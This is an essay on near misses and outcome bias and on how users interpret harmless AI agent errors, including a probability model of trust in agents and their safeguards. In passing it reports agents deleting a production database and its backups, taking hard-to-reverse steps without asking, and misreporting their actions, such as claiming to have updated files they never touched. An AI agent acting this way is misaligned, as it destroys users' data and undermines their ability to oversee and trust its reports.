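# Near misses and outcome bias in how users interpret harmless AI agent errors

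## Which harmless AI agent errors are near misses?

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files or sending messages, as well as by producing text. Some agent errors do no lasting damage because a person stops them in time, a backup undoes them, or they happen not to affect anything of value. Researchers in risk and management have studied such escapes, which they call near misses, since at least 2008, in settings such as hurricanes, space missions and oil drilling. They mainly worry that people who escape harm by luck feel safer than they should. Whether users of AI agents react the same way is a newer question with little direct evidence. The answer also depends on which agent errors count as near misses, because the definition varies between fields.

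### What a user hands over

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) describe how agents change the division of labor between user and machine. A chatbot supplies information or advice, and the user does the work. A user who delegates to an agent hands over both a task and the authority to decide how to carry it out. That authority is hard to withhold, because people give short instructions such as "fix a piece of code" and leave the steps open. The agent has to interpret the request, choose its actions and report the result, and it can depart from the user's expectations at any of these stages. Delegation is also becoming more common. Mittal and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which users delegated a task to its coding agent, Claude Code, in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% in August 2025.

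An AI agent's error can take effect at once because the agent can already edit the files, use the account or send the message, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reported failures in how agents handled delegated work. In 7.5% of these, the agent had acted on something outside the task, and in 4.2% it had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. These are shares of complaints, and people complain about what stands out to them, so the figures don't measure how often agents err.

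In April 2026, an AI agent was doing a routine job in the test environment of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Instead of halting, it deleted a storage volume that held the live database and its backups, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the cloud provider later recovered the data, apparently in full. The error was still not harmless, because PocketOS and its customers had already been through a 30-hour outage, which the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) treats as direct harm.

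In a milder, invented case, a developer at a small online shop tells an agent to clean the shop's test database. The agent connects to the live database instead and deletes the table of customer orders. The shop backs up its live data once a day, at noon, and the agent deletes the table at 12:40, so the newest backup happens to be 40 minutes old. By the end of the afternoon, the developer has restored the table and re-entered by hand the two orders that came in after noon, so nothing is missing.

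The shop had a backup by design, but it was lucky that the backup was so recent. Had the agent run an hour earlier, the newest copy would have dated from noon the day before, and the shop would have lost nearly 24 hours of orders. If such a deletion is equally likely at any minute of the day, the chance that the newest backup is no more than 40 minutes old is 40 in 1,440, or just under 3%. On average, it will be 12 hours old.

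### The condition that chance averted the harm

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes near misses as events in which chance played a role in averting failure. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses a slightly stricter definition, in which a near miss has "some nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster" but, by chance, does not end that way. There must have been a real danger, though the definition puts no number on "nontrivial", and luck must have averted it. Dillon's *Close encounters* gives the examples of a random pattern of trees that saves a house from a mudslide and a hurricane that weakens just before it hits a city. In neither case did anyone's precautions prevent the disaster. A rescue that succeeds through somebody's effort, and not by chance, would fall outside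 the definition.

The condition matters because a working safeguard will probably still be there next time, but luck may not be. The trees may not stand in the way of the next mudslide. Someone who feels safer after a lucky escape is therefore taking comfort from something unreliable. Dillon and Tinsley set out to study this mistake.

People who run safety reporting systems mostly have a different purpose, and they define near misses more broadly. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004), an American report on medical error, counts any act or omission that could have harmed a patient but did not, whether because of chance, prevention or mitigation. In its examples, a patient happens not to react to a drug that is wrong for him (chance), a nurse notices a potentially lethal overdose on a prescription before giving it (prevention), and staff discover early that a patient has received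 a lethal overdose and give an antidote (mitigation). Only the first plainly meets Dillon and Tinsley's definition.

Hospitals define near misses broadly on purpose. The Institute of Medicine estimates that near misses are 7 to 100 times as common as harmful events, so a hospital that collects them learns much faster, about its strengths as well as its weaknesses. In the underlying model, an initial failure creates a dangerous situation, official barriers such as double checks don't deal with it, and an informal recovery, usually by people, prevents harm. Hospitals want to learn from the recovery as well as the failure, but an experimenter studying whether people mistake luck for safety needs to exclude recoveries that didn't depend on luck.

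Some definitions leave luck out. A paper on nursing interns, *Correlation Between Self‐Efficacy and Problem‐Solving Behavioral Intentions Regarding Near Misses*, defines a near miss as an error that is detected, intercepted or corrected before it does harm, which is close to the reverse of Dillon and Tinsley's idea. A glossary from Hamad Medical Corporation, a hospital group in Qatar, defines a near miss as an incident that did not reach the patient, and uses "no harm incident" for one that reached the patient but did no discernible harm. The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *Near Miss Management* also requires that the event did not reach the patient, but accepts either chance or timely intervention as the reason.

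Even a single definition of a near miss can mix luck with early detection. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer for clinicians, first requires an escape "only because of chance" but then also allows early detection. It counts as a near miss a case in which a nurse brings pills to the wrong patient, who recognizes the mistake and refuses them. *Patient Safety Definitions*, a briefing by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, gives an example in which luck has no obvious part: a laboratory discovers a mislabeled specimen that might otherwise have led to an incident.

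Outside medicine, Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), working for the US Department of Defense, require only that an event could have had serious consequences but had few or none. Under a definition from OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, quoted by the Texas Department of Insurance, an event is a near miss if a slight shift in time or position could easily have caused damage or injury. In the shop's case, a shift of an hour would have lost it a day of orders.

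The same disagreement exists in AI governance. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use. The AI Incident Database includes alleged "near harm", while the OECD's definition of an AI incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident both require harm to have occurred. The OECD separately classifies events that could plausibly lead to an incident as AI hazards, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on security reporting for agents, uses "near misses" for events that could have caused harm but did not, whether or not chance prevented it. Mature high-risk industries run systems for collecting near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. As a result, there is no good count of harmless agent errors under any definition.

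### Caught, reverted and lucky errors

For agents, it is more useful to sort harmless errors by what kept them harmless. A caught error is one that a person or an automatic check stops before it takes effect. A reverted error takes effect, and then someone or something undoes it. A lucky error meets no safeguard and is harmless only by chance. The shop's deleted table is a reverted error, but small changes to the story would make it a caught or lucky one.

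The table checks five versions against three definitions. The medical definitions were not written for software, so "reaching the patient" here means taking effect on the live data.

| What happens at the shop | Kind of error | Dillon and Tinsley | Institute of Medicine | Hamad Medical Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The live database refuses the command, because the agent's login cannot delete tables | Caught | No | Yes (prevention) | Yes |
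| The developer happens to glance at the screen and cancels the command | Caught | Yes, if only chance put her there | Yes (prevention) | Yes |
| The developer restores the table from a backup that runs every hour | Reverted | No | Yes (mitigation) | No |
| The developer restores it from a daily backup that happens to be 40 minutes old | Reverted | Yes, in part | Yes (mitigation) | No |
| The agent deletes a table that nobody uses any more, and no backup exists | Lucky | Yes | Yes (chance) | No ("no harm incident") |

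The fourth row, the original example, is the hardest to classify. Under the 2008 wording it is a near miss, because chance played a role. Under the 2012 wording, the answer depends on which disaster is meant. If the disaster is losing the order table for good, the event was a success for the daily backup, which was there to prevent that, and chance had little to do with it. If the disaster is losing a day of orders, the event was a near miss, because only the hour of the deletion prevented that loss. A user who notices only the backup's success will overlook the near miss.

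Deleting an abandoned table, as in the last row, is a near miss only if the agent could as easily have deleted one that mattered. If its login gave it access only to abandoned tables, there was no real danger, and the first condition fails. Lucky errors are therefore the typical near misses in Dillon and Tinsley's sense, while caught and reverted errors qualify only when chance helped prevent harm. Results from their experiments apply most directly to lucky errors and need more caution when applied to caught and reverted ones.

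Lucky errors leave few traces, however, because no command was refused and no table had to be restored. If nobody notices an error, it cannot influence anyone's judgment. The agent's own account may not reveal the error either, since agents misreported their actions in 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected. In one case, a user discovered that one of 15 files had never been updated, although the agent had reported otherwise.

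The same researchers asked 73 experienced users to rate failures from short written scenarios. Participants thought the most severe types of failure were also the hardest to notice. Their reported experience fit this pattern. Fifteen of 17 raters had encountered an agent that gave in to their opinion against the evidence, which is visible in the conversation, but only 1 of 14 had encountered one that exposed private information. Such exposure may be rare, or it may mostly happen out of sight. The ratings are opinions, and nobody tested whether participants would have noticed the failures. Still, they suggest that the harmless errors users know about are an unrepresentative and possibly mild sample of those that occur.

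### Outcome bias and perceived risk

Suppose the shop's owner later asks whether it was sensible to give the agent a login that opened both databases. A fair answer depends on what the developer knew that morning. Outcome bias is the habit of judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out instead. The owner shows this bias if they are unconcerned about the login because the orders were recovered, but would have been furious if the deletion had happened at 11:40, since the login, the agent and the instruction are the same in both cases.

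Outcome bias affects how people judge a past decision, while perceived risk is how dangerous their current situation feels, as distinct from its calculated probability of harm. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the feeling from the probability because one can change without the other. The developer might put the chance that the agent confuses the databases at 1 in 200 both before and after the accident, yet feel less worried about the next clean-up. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules. Dillon likewise says the change is more in people's sense of the danger or consequences than in their estimate of likelihood. If that is right, telling users an agent's error rate may do little to correct a false sense of safety.

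A near miss does not always lower perceived risk. Tinsley and colleagues distinguish near misses that people interpret as disasters that did not occur from those that people interpret as disasters that almost happened. The first are usually called resilient near misses and suggest a robust system, while the second are called vulnerable near misses and suggest a fragile one. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health professionals, points out that these are ways of seeing an event more than kinds of event. Two true statements about the shop's afternoon illustrate this. "The backup worked and we were running again within the hour" is a resilient reading, and "An hour earlier and we would have lost a day of orders" is a vulnerable one.

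### Two opposed predictions for agents

Risk compensation is easy to confuse with the near-miss effect. In risk compensation, a safeguard encourages risk-taking before any error has occurred, as when a developer gives an agent the live login on its first day because the shop has backups. The near-miss effect occurs only after an error, when the developer sees it end well and then feels safer or takes more risk.

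The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because the developer also learns from a successful restore that the backup works, and she may rely on it more for that reason alone. To separate them, a study could tell all participants the same things about the backup, including that it has passed a test, and show an error to only some of them. Any extra risk-taking in that group could not then come from knowing more about the safeguard. Lucky errors would allow an even clearer test, because they involve no safeguard to learn about.

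Existing research leads to conflicting predictions about how users will respond to an agent's harmless errors. If they respond as people have responded to near misses with hurricanes and oil wells, a harmless error will reassure them, and they will delegate more or check less, though this is an inference from other hazards. Research on algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err even when it performs better than the alternative, suggests that any visible error will put users off, even if it does no harm. Repetition could make reassurance more likely, through the gradual acceptance of rule-breaking that sociologists call normalization of deviance.

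Both predictions might hold for the same person. The developer may think less of the agent because it confused two databases, but worry less about the next job because the last one ended well. A questionnaire with a single item on "trust" would combine these reactions and might show no change. Whether she changes the agent's access afterward would be better evidence.

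## Do people read a near miss as a success or as a warning?

A person who judges decisions by their results will tend to read a near miss as a success because it ended well. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) measured the tendency to judge decisions by their results in five experiments on medical decisions and gambles. Twenty years later, Dillon and Tinsley asked how people judge a decision that almost ended in failure, and whether they take more risk afterward.

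### The same decision with a good or a bad ending

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The students rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision.

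A bad outcome can be fair evidence of a bad decision, because an observer rarely knows everything the decision-maker knew. A patient's death, for example, might suggest that the physician ignored a warning sign. Baron and Hershey ruled out that inference by giving the students all the information the physician had, including the 8% risk. The outcome then added no evidence about the quality of the decision, but it still changed the students' ratings. On average, they rated the physician's decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in how they ended, the average gap was 0.70 points.

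Each student saw both versions of a case, some distance apart. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the bias.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome ought to affect the rating. Seven said it should not, and one was unsure. Those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successes higher.

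Gambles produced the same pattern. In the third experiment, 40 people judged a man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. People can also take account of what might have happened, at least when someone tells them. When the man took the certain $200, they rated him at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 if they learned that it would have won.

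Baron and Hershey suggest several reasons for the bias. Judging by results is usually a sensible rule, and people may apply it where it doesn't fit. An outcome may also draw attention to the arguments that it seems to confirm. In the second experiment, 41 people rated the importance of arguments for and against each decision. They rated the arguments for a physician's decision to operate as more important after a good outcome. This didn't happen when the patient had made the decision, or when the decision concerned a diagnostic test, so attention can explain only part of the bias. Some people also treat luck as a lasting personal quality. One participant wrote that a good outcome showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions."

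None of the surgery cases contains an obvious mistake. Baron and Hershey describe an earlier experiment that comes closer to a harmless error. Mitchell and Kalb (1981) asked nurses to judge other nurses' poor work, such as leaving a bed rail down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others nothing happened. The outcome affected how responsible the nurses thought their colleagues were and how probable they thought the harm had been. Part of this effect could be reasonable, because a fall may reveal that the patient was sleeping restlessly, which the colleague could have noticed. Baron and Hershey fixed the probabilities in their own cases to avoid this ambiguity.

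### Letting someone else decide

The outcome of a decision can affect how competent people expect the decision-maker to be in future, as well as how they rate the decision itself. In Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment, 29 people also predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, as if prospective patients were going to use the predictions. They gave physicians 3.4 points more on average after a good outcome. Baron and Hershey told participants that hospital staff, not the physician, always carried out the procedure, so surgical skill could not explain the difference. They had also excluded everyone who thought that outcomes were relevant to competence.

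The fifth experiment is the closest to delegating to an AI agent, although the participants were handing decisions to another student. Baron asked 111 students in his class on thinking and decision-making to imagine a partner who chose gambles for both of them. Each gamble would pay both students $20 or nothing. The participants first said whether they would let the partner make two more choices, under terms ranging from being paid $5 to paying $5. They then read how the partner's first two choices had turned out and answered the same questions again.

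The partner had picked one card from each of two decks, and a red card won. An ordinary deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, while a "mystery" deck had an unknown mix. The table shows how many participants became more or less willing to let the partner decide.

| Deck the partner chose first | Result of both choices | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery | Won | 13 | 1 | 15 |
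| Mystery | Lost | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary | Won | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary | Lost | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Most participants, 67 of the 111, didn't change their answers. Those who did mostly judged the partner by the result, even when it was misleading. A partner who started with the mystery deck always switched to the ordinary deck for the second choice. If every mix of colors was equally likely at the start, drawing a winning red card raises the expected share of red cards in the mystery deck from a half to about two-thirds, so a partner who won should have stayed with it. A losing black card lowers the expected share to about one-third, so a partner who lost was right to switch. Participants still became more willing to rely on the winner, who had made the worse second choice.

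The experiment shows that luck can change how willing people are to hand over a decision. It included only wins and losses, so it cannot show what people do after an error that was harmless only by luck.

### A larger test of outcome bias

Twenty students is a small sample, but in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated part of the first experiment with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. They used only the heart case and showed each participant a single version. Before continuing, participants had to correctly answer questions about the case, including one about the 8% risk.

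Participants rated the physician's decision at 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases in 1988. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly, because their participants saw only one version and had no earlier answer to repeat.

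Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought that the outcome should count. When asked whether they should take it into account, they gave an average answer of 4.4 out of 5 after a success and 4.2 after a failure. Many people may therefore not see judging by results as a mistake. Only 44 participants said that the outcome should probably or definitely not count, and they showed the bias too, with average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

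FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 1988 paper and records it as successful. The term "outcome bias" can also refer to moral judgments. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* describes a failed attempt to reproduce evidence that chance outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems. The evidence for outcome bias is therefore strongest for judgments of how well someone decided.

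Neither the original researchers nor Aiyer and colleagues included a group that rated the decision without knowing its outcome, so their results cannot show whether a success raises people's ratings, a failure lowers them, or both. This is the main question for near misses, because a near miss is dangerous only if it leaves people more confident than they would have been without it.

### The manager of a space mission

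In Dillon and Tinsley's first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failed mission. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

The bias shows when people rate a lucky manager above one who failed. If only chance separates the near miss from the failure, the two managers decided equally well and deserve the same rating. Giving the lucky manager and a successful one similar ratings is not necessarily wrong, since their decisions may have been equally good or bad. Dillon and Tinsley are concerned with learning. A near miss contains information about a weakness, but an organization that treats the manager as successful has little reason to look for it. NASA's own people rated the managers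 much as students did, which suggests that familiarity with space missions is not enough to prevent such ratings.

"Similar" here means that the ratings did not differ significantly. Participants could still have rated the lucky manager slightly lower, but any such penalty was small compared with the penalty for failing.

### Choosing a risk after a near miss

In Dillon and Tinsley's second set of studies, participants made a risky decision themselves instead of judging someone else's. They worked on a simulated mission and chose between a safer and a riskier course. The screenshots they published with the paper show that everyone read the same data on failures, but only the near-miss group then read another paragraph, about near misses. Any difference in what the two groups chose must come from that paragraph.

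The near-miss group more often chose the riskier course. The screenshots include an explanation of the students' payoffs, so at least some of the students seem to have had money at stake, which makes their choices more informative than answers about an imaginary situation.

The extra paragraph could have encouraged risk in two ways. It might have persuaded people that failure was less probable than the data suggested, which would make the riskier course more attractive. Revising a probability in light of new evidence is called Bayesian updating. Alternatively, people might have kept the same probability in mind but found it less worrying.

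Dillon and Tinsley examined several explanations, including Bayesian updating, and concluded that a change in perceived risk fits better. Participants with near-miss information perceived less risk, which led them to the riskier choice, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Some participants may have lowered that estimate too. Whether doing so would have been justified depends on what the near miss reveals about the system.

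### Flood insurance and evacuation

In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied two decisions about how to prepare for a storm. In the first study, participants decided whether to buy flood insurance, and those who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy it. According to a press release on Newswise, some of them chose no insurance at all.

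The near miss reduced the protection chosen by both members of the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. The press release calls the second group experts, which may be an overstatement, but they presumably knew more than most people about how storms and floods behave.

In the second study, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and the researchers varied the stated probability that it would do damage. Dillon and colleagues still found a strong effect of near-miss information, which made participants less willing to leave. This helps to rule out the explanation that people use a near miss only to estimate an unknown probability, because a stated figure should then have made the near miss irrelevant.

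Dillon's explanation in the press release is that people may accept that a near miss depended on chance and still come to see the good outcome as more certain. Baron and Hershey's students were similarly inconsistent, agreeing that outcomes should not affect their judgments but letting them do so anyway. In both cases, reminding people that luck was involved may not be enough to change how they judge.

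The participants in these studies read about a near miss and had not necessarily lived through one. A written summary leaves out the fear that a real storm can cause, the days of preparation, and the damage to other people's homes, any of which could make an actual near miss more alarming than its description. But someone who has sat safely through a storm may find the experience more reassuring than any text.

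### Optimism and the willingness to take risks

People who go without insurance after a near miss might have become more willing to take risks, or they might expect things to turn out well. Dillon and Tinsley (2015) tried to distinguish these explanations in the first experiment of *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*. All participants faced a hurricane threat. One group had no information about earlier storms, a second learned of a near miss that had done no harm, and a third learned of a near miss with a conspicuous negative detail.

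The second group was less likely to take protective measures than either of the others. The comparison with the first group, which the outcome-bias experiments lacked, shows that a harmless near miss made people less cautious than having no history at all. The third group shows that near misses don't always reassure people. In their 2012 experiments, Tinsley and colleagues found that whether people see a near miss as a sign of resilience or vulnerability can determine how they react.

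Dillon and Tinsley also measured each participant's general willingness to take risks (risk propensity) and general optimism. Risk propensity was similar across the three groups, but optimism differed and mediated the effect. This means the statistics are consistent with a near miss making people more optimistic, and that optimism making them less likely to protect themselves. On this account, people who have escaped harm take fewer precautions because they expect the next storm to go well too, not because they have become more willing to take risks.

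The researchers controlled what participants read about earlier storms but not how optimistic they felt, so something else that changes along with optimism, such as reduced worry, could explain part of the result. The result is also hard to combine with the 2008 finding on perceived risk, because perceived risk concerns a particular hazard, while general optimism extends to other parts of life. If a lucky escape raises general optimism, it might also make people careless about unrelated dangers, but an experiment on one hurricane cannot show that.

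### What airlines learned from near misses

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University worked with Dillon and Tinsley to look for a similar pattern in data on large US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a category that the industry recognized and that people already knew had caused accidents. When a near miss fitted no recognized category, or one that nobody considered especially dangerous, the airlines tended to miss the chance to improve.

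Airlines improved when the danger in a near miss was already familiar, and participants in the hurricane experiment protected themselves when the description of a near miss included something bad. In both settings, an event that merely ended well did little to make people more cautious.

The airline results cannot show that how people interpreted near misses caused the difference. A type of event with a history of accidents is likely to bring regulatory attention, new procedures and extra training, which could improve safety whatever an airline's managers think of the latest close call. The study also used the International Civil Aviation Organization's broad definition of a near miss, which covers any occurrence short of an accident that affected or could have affected the safety of a flight. The definition doesn't require luck, so some of these events were probably cases where a safeguard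 worked as intended.

Madsen and his coauthors give an example of how hard near misses are to interpret. Surveillance equipment recorded a month of ground movements at four US airports. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway, but aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times in Atlanta, 8 times at John F. Kennedy in New York, 6 times in Minneapolis and 5 times in Memphis. Atlanta also had by far the most traffic. For every 10,000 times aircraft came into each other's vicinity, there were about 3 near misses in Memphis and less than 1 in Atlanta.

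A high rate of near misses could mean that an airport is more likely to have a collision in future, or that its pilots and controllers are good at handling aircraft at close quarters, a possibility that Madsen and his coauthors raise for Atlanta. A month without collisions is consistent with both explanations, so people who want to believe that their airport is safe can find support in the same figures that worry others.

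An organization's priorities may influence whether its staff see a near miss as a success or a warning. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, a later study that Madsen coauthored found that people at NASA recognized more near misses when the organization stressed a project's significance, and when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. How often people notice near misses can therefore change, even at NASA, where staff had judged lucky managers kindly in 2008.

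### Evidence from other researchers

All of these near-miss studies come from Dillon, Tinsley and a small circle of coauthors. No independent team seems to have directly replicated the space-mission or hurricane experiments, and nobody seems to have published a failed replication. Aiyer and colleagues confirmed that people rate successes above failures, but they did not test near misses, so their work supports only part of the account. Participants in all these studies judged people, missions and storms, so applying the results to AI agents is an inference.

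In *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses*, Wu, van Dijk and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier research had relied on anecdotal scenarios or single decisions, so they built a wheel-of-fortune game in which people bet real money many times. In their first experiment, 51 students bet between 10 and 90 pence and rated how lucky they felt after the spinner stopped. Sometimes it stopped on a neutral segment just beside one that would have cost them a multiple of their stake. These near losses cost the players nothing and made them feel luckier. A second experiment with 104 people produced the same overall pattern.

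A player can feel lucky without feeling safe, since they may have understood that the spinner could have stopped a few degrees further on. Dillon and Tinsley's participants, by contrast, judged a lucky manager as though luck had played no part. The two reactions would lead to similar behavior only in people who expect their luck to last, as some of Baron and Hershey's participants did. Players of the wheel game also had no choice about whether to buy a safeguard. The game therefore confirms that people react to narrowly avoided losses, but it doesn't test whether those losses make them less careful.

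Some studies of outcome bias come closer to real decisions. Among those that Aiyer and colleagues cite, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) found that basketball coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn little from it. A team that wins by a point has played about as well as one that loses by a point, so its coach has about as much reason to make changes. These coaches are professionals whose decisions affect their own results, and they appear to treat a narrow win as a success. König-Kersting and colleagues (2021) found that the outcomes of risky investments affected people's trust in financial agents even when the outcomes were random. Their study is closer to delegating a task, but it again compares good results with bad ones and leaves out near misses.

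Real hurricanes provide the clearest contrary evidence. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) of how people responded to two hurricanes in 1996. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina. Dow and Cutter found no evidence of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who had been through that false alarm would ignore the warnings about Hurricane Fran later that year.

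A false alarm differs slightly from a near miss, because someone who has lost faith in the forecasters may ignore a warning without feeling any safer about hurricanes, whereas the near-miss effect is that people feel safer. Still, if a storm that turns away reliably made people less willing to evacuate, we would expect to see that in the residents' response to Fran. People facing an actual hurricane can watch the forecast change and see what their neighbors do, while participants in an experiment have only a page of text. That extra information may weaken the near-miss effect.

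## When does a harmless error justify more trust?

Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes justified, although people who read the near miss as a disaster that did not occur "illegitimately underestimate" later danger, according to an abstract by Tinsley and colleagues quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. When a safeguard blocks a bad deletion, the developer learns that the agent makes errors, which should worry her, and that the safeguard works, which should reassure her. Which lesson should count for more depends on how much she already knew about the agent and the safeguard. A small probability model with invented starting numbers makes this precise. It describes what users should conclude and is not based on measurements of what they do conclude.

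### Counting errors and catches

If an agent errs on a task with probability q, and a safeguard stops or undoes the error with probability c, the task ends in harm with probability q(1−c). For example, an agent that errs on 5% of tasks, with a safeguard that stops or undoes 80% of errors, causes harm on 1% of tasks.

The developer doesn't know q or c exactly, so she represents her uncertainty about each with a Beta distribution, which is described by two counts. Using Beta(1,19) for q is like having seen 20 tasks, one with an error and 19 without. Her best estimate of q is the first count divided by the total, which is 1/20, or 5%. Each new task adds one to the matching count. The counts can also represent a hunch, in which case their total is the number of observations she thinks the hunch is worth.

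The total of the two Beta parameters determines how quickly she should revise her estimate. Beta(1,19) and Beta(50,950) both give an expected error rate of 5%. One more error raises the first estimate to 2 in 21, or 9.5%, but the second only to 51 in 1,001, or 5.1%.

If learning about the agent doesn't change her estimate for the safeguard, and vice versa, she can multiply the two estimates to get the expected harm per task. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses the same distribution to describe how much people say they trust a robot after each task, while here it describes how much trust the evidence supports.

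### A new agent

Suppose the agent has made one error in 20 tasks for the shop, so q, its error rate, is Beta(1,19). The shop's safeguard has stopped four of five errors, including some made by people, so c, the chance that it stops an error, is Beta(4,1). The expected probability of harm is 5% × 20%, or 1.0% per task.

A clean task lowers the estimated error rate to 1 in 21 and expected harm to 0.95%. After a caught error, the agent has made two errors in 21 tasks and the safeguard has stopped five errors out of six, so expected harm is 9.5% × 16.7%, or 1.6%. The developer should trust the safeguard more but worry more about the next task, because her estimate of the error rate has almost doubled while the share of errors that get past the safeguard has fallen by only a sixth.

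Now suppose that there is no safeguard, but the agent's errors delete tables at random and the developer knows that only 20% of the tables are in use. Expected harm again starts at 1.0%. If the agent deletes an abandoned table, her estimate of the error rate rises to 9.5% as before, but she learns nothing new about the chance that an error is harmless, so expected harm rises to 1.9%. It would rise to the same figure if the agent had deleted a table in use, because only luck determines which table an error deletes.

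Knowing the odds is like drawing from the ordinary deck in Baron and Hershey's card experiment. If the developer had only guessed that 20% of her tables were in use, her case would be like the mystery deck, and hitting an abandoned table would be some evidence that the true share was lower. If her guess carried as much weight as five observations, expected harm would rise to 1.6%, as it does after a caught error.

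Psychologists have disagreed about when it is a mistake to judge a decision by its result. Hershey and Baron argued in 1992 that research on such judgments had failed to show that they were biased. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that good decisions end well, this one ended well, and so it was good. A good result is still some evidence of a good decision if good results are more common after good decisions than after bad ones. But when the developer knows how likely an error was to be harmless by luck, an error is equally likely to hit an abandoned table whether or not the agent is reliable, so the harmless result is no evidence in the agent's favor.

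### An untested safeguard

A caught error can also lower expected harm. Suppose the agent has made 50 errors in 1,000 tasks, so q is Beta(50,950). The developer installed the safeguard yesterday and has no idea how well it works, so she describes c as Beta(1,1), which treats every value as equally likely and gives an estimate of 50%. Expected harm is 2.5%. After one caught error, the estimated error rate rises from 5% to 5.1%, but the safeguard's estimated success rate rises from 50% to 67%, so expected harm falls to 1.7%.

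The user already expected the agent to make errors at about this rate, so she learned little from one more. But the safeguard caught this one, which was the first evidence that it works. That evidence should make her feel safer.

| Expected harm per task | New agent, tested safeguard | New agent, known odds of luck | Well-known agent, untested safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
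| After a clean task | 0.95% | 0.95% | 2.5% |
| After a harmless error | 1.6% (caught) | 1.9% (lucky) | 1.7% (caught) |
| After a harmful error | 3.2% | 1.9% | 3.4% |

Let a be the number of errors in the agent's record, n the number of tasks, and m the number of errors that have reached the safeguard, with each number including the counts that represent prior belief. A caught error multiplies the estimated error rate by (a+1)n/(a(n+1)) and the estimated share of errors that get past the safeguard by m/(m+1). Expected harm falls if a(n+m+1) is greater than nm, which is always true when a is at least as large as m. The new agent had one error in its record and the safeguard had faced five, while the well-known agent had 50 and the safeguard had faced two. For an agent that errs on 5% of tasks, behind the safeguard that has stopped four errors out of five, a caught error lowers expected harm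 once the record is longer than 94 tasks.

### Where the bias lies

A developer who treats a lucky error like a clean task will expect harm on 0.95% of tasks when she should expect it on 1.9%. This is the mistake near-miss researchers worry about. It would also be a mistake for the hurricane participants who had been told the probability of damage.

Another mistake is to credit the agent when the safeguard caught its error. The developer may remember only that the new agent finished another job without trouble and lower her estimate of its error rate to 4.8%, when she should raise it to 9.5%. If she then decides that the agent no longer needs the safeguard, she will expect half as much harm as she should. Even with the well-known agent, where she is right to feel safer, the estimated error rate goes up slightly. The evidence supports giving that agent more work behind the safeguard, but not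 removing the safeguard.

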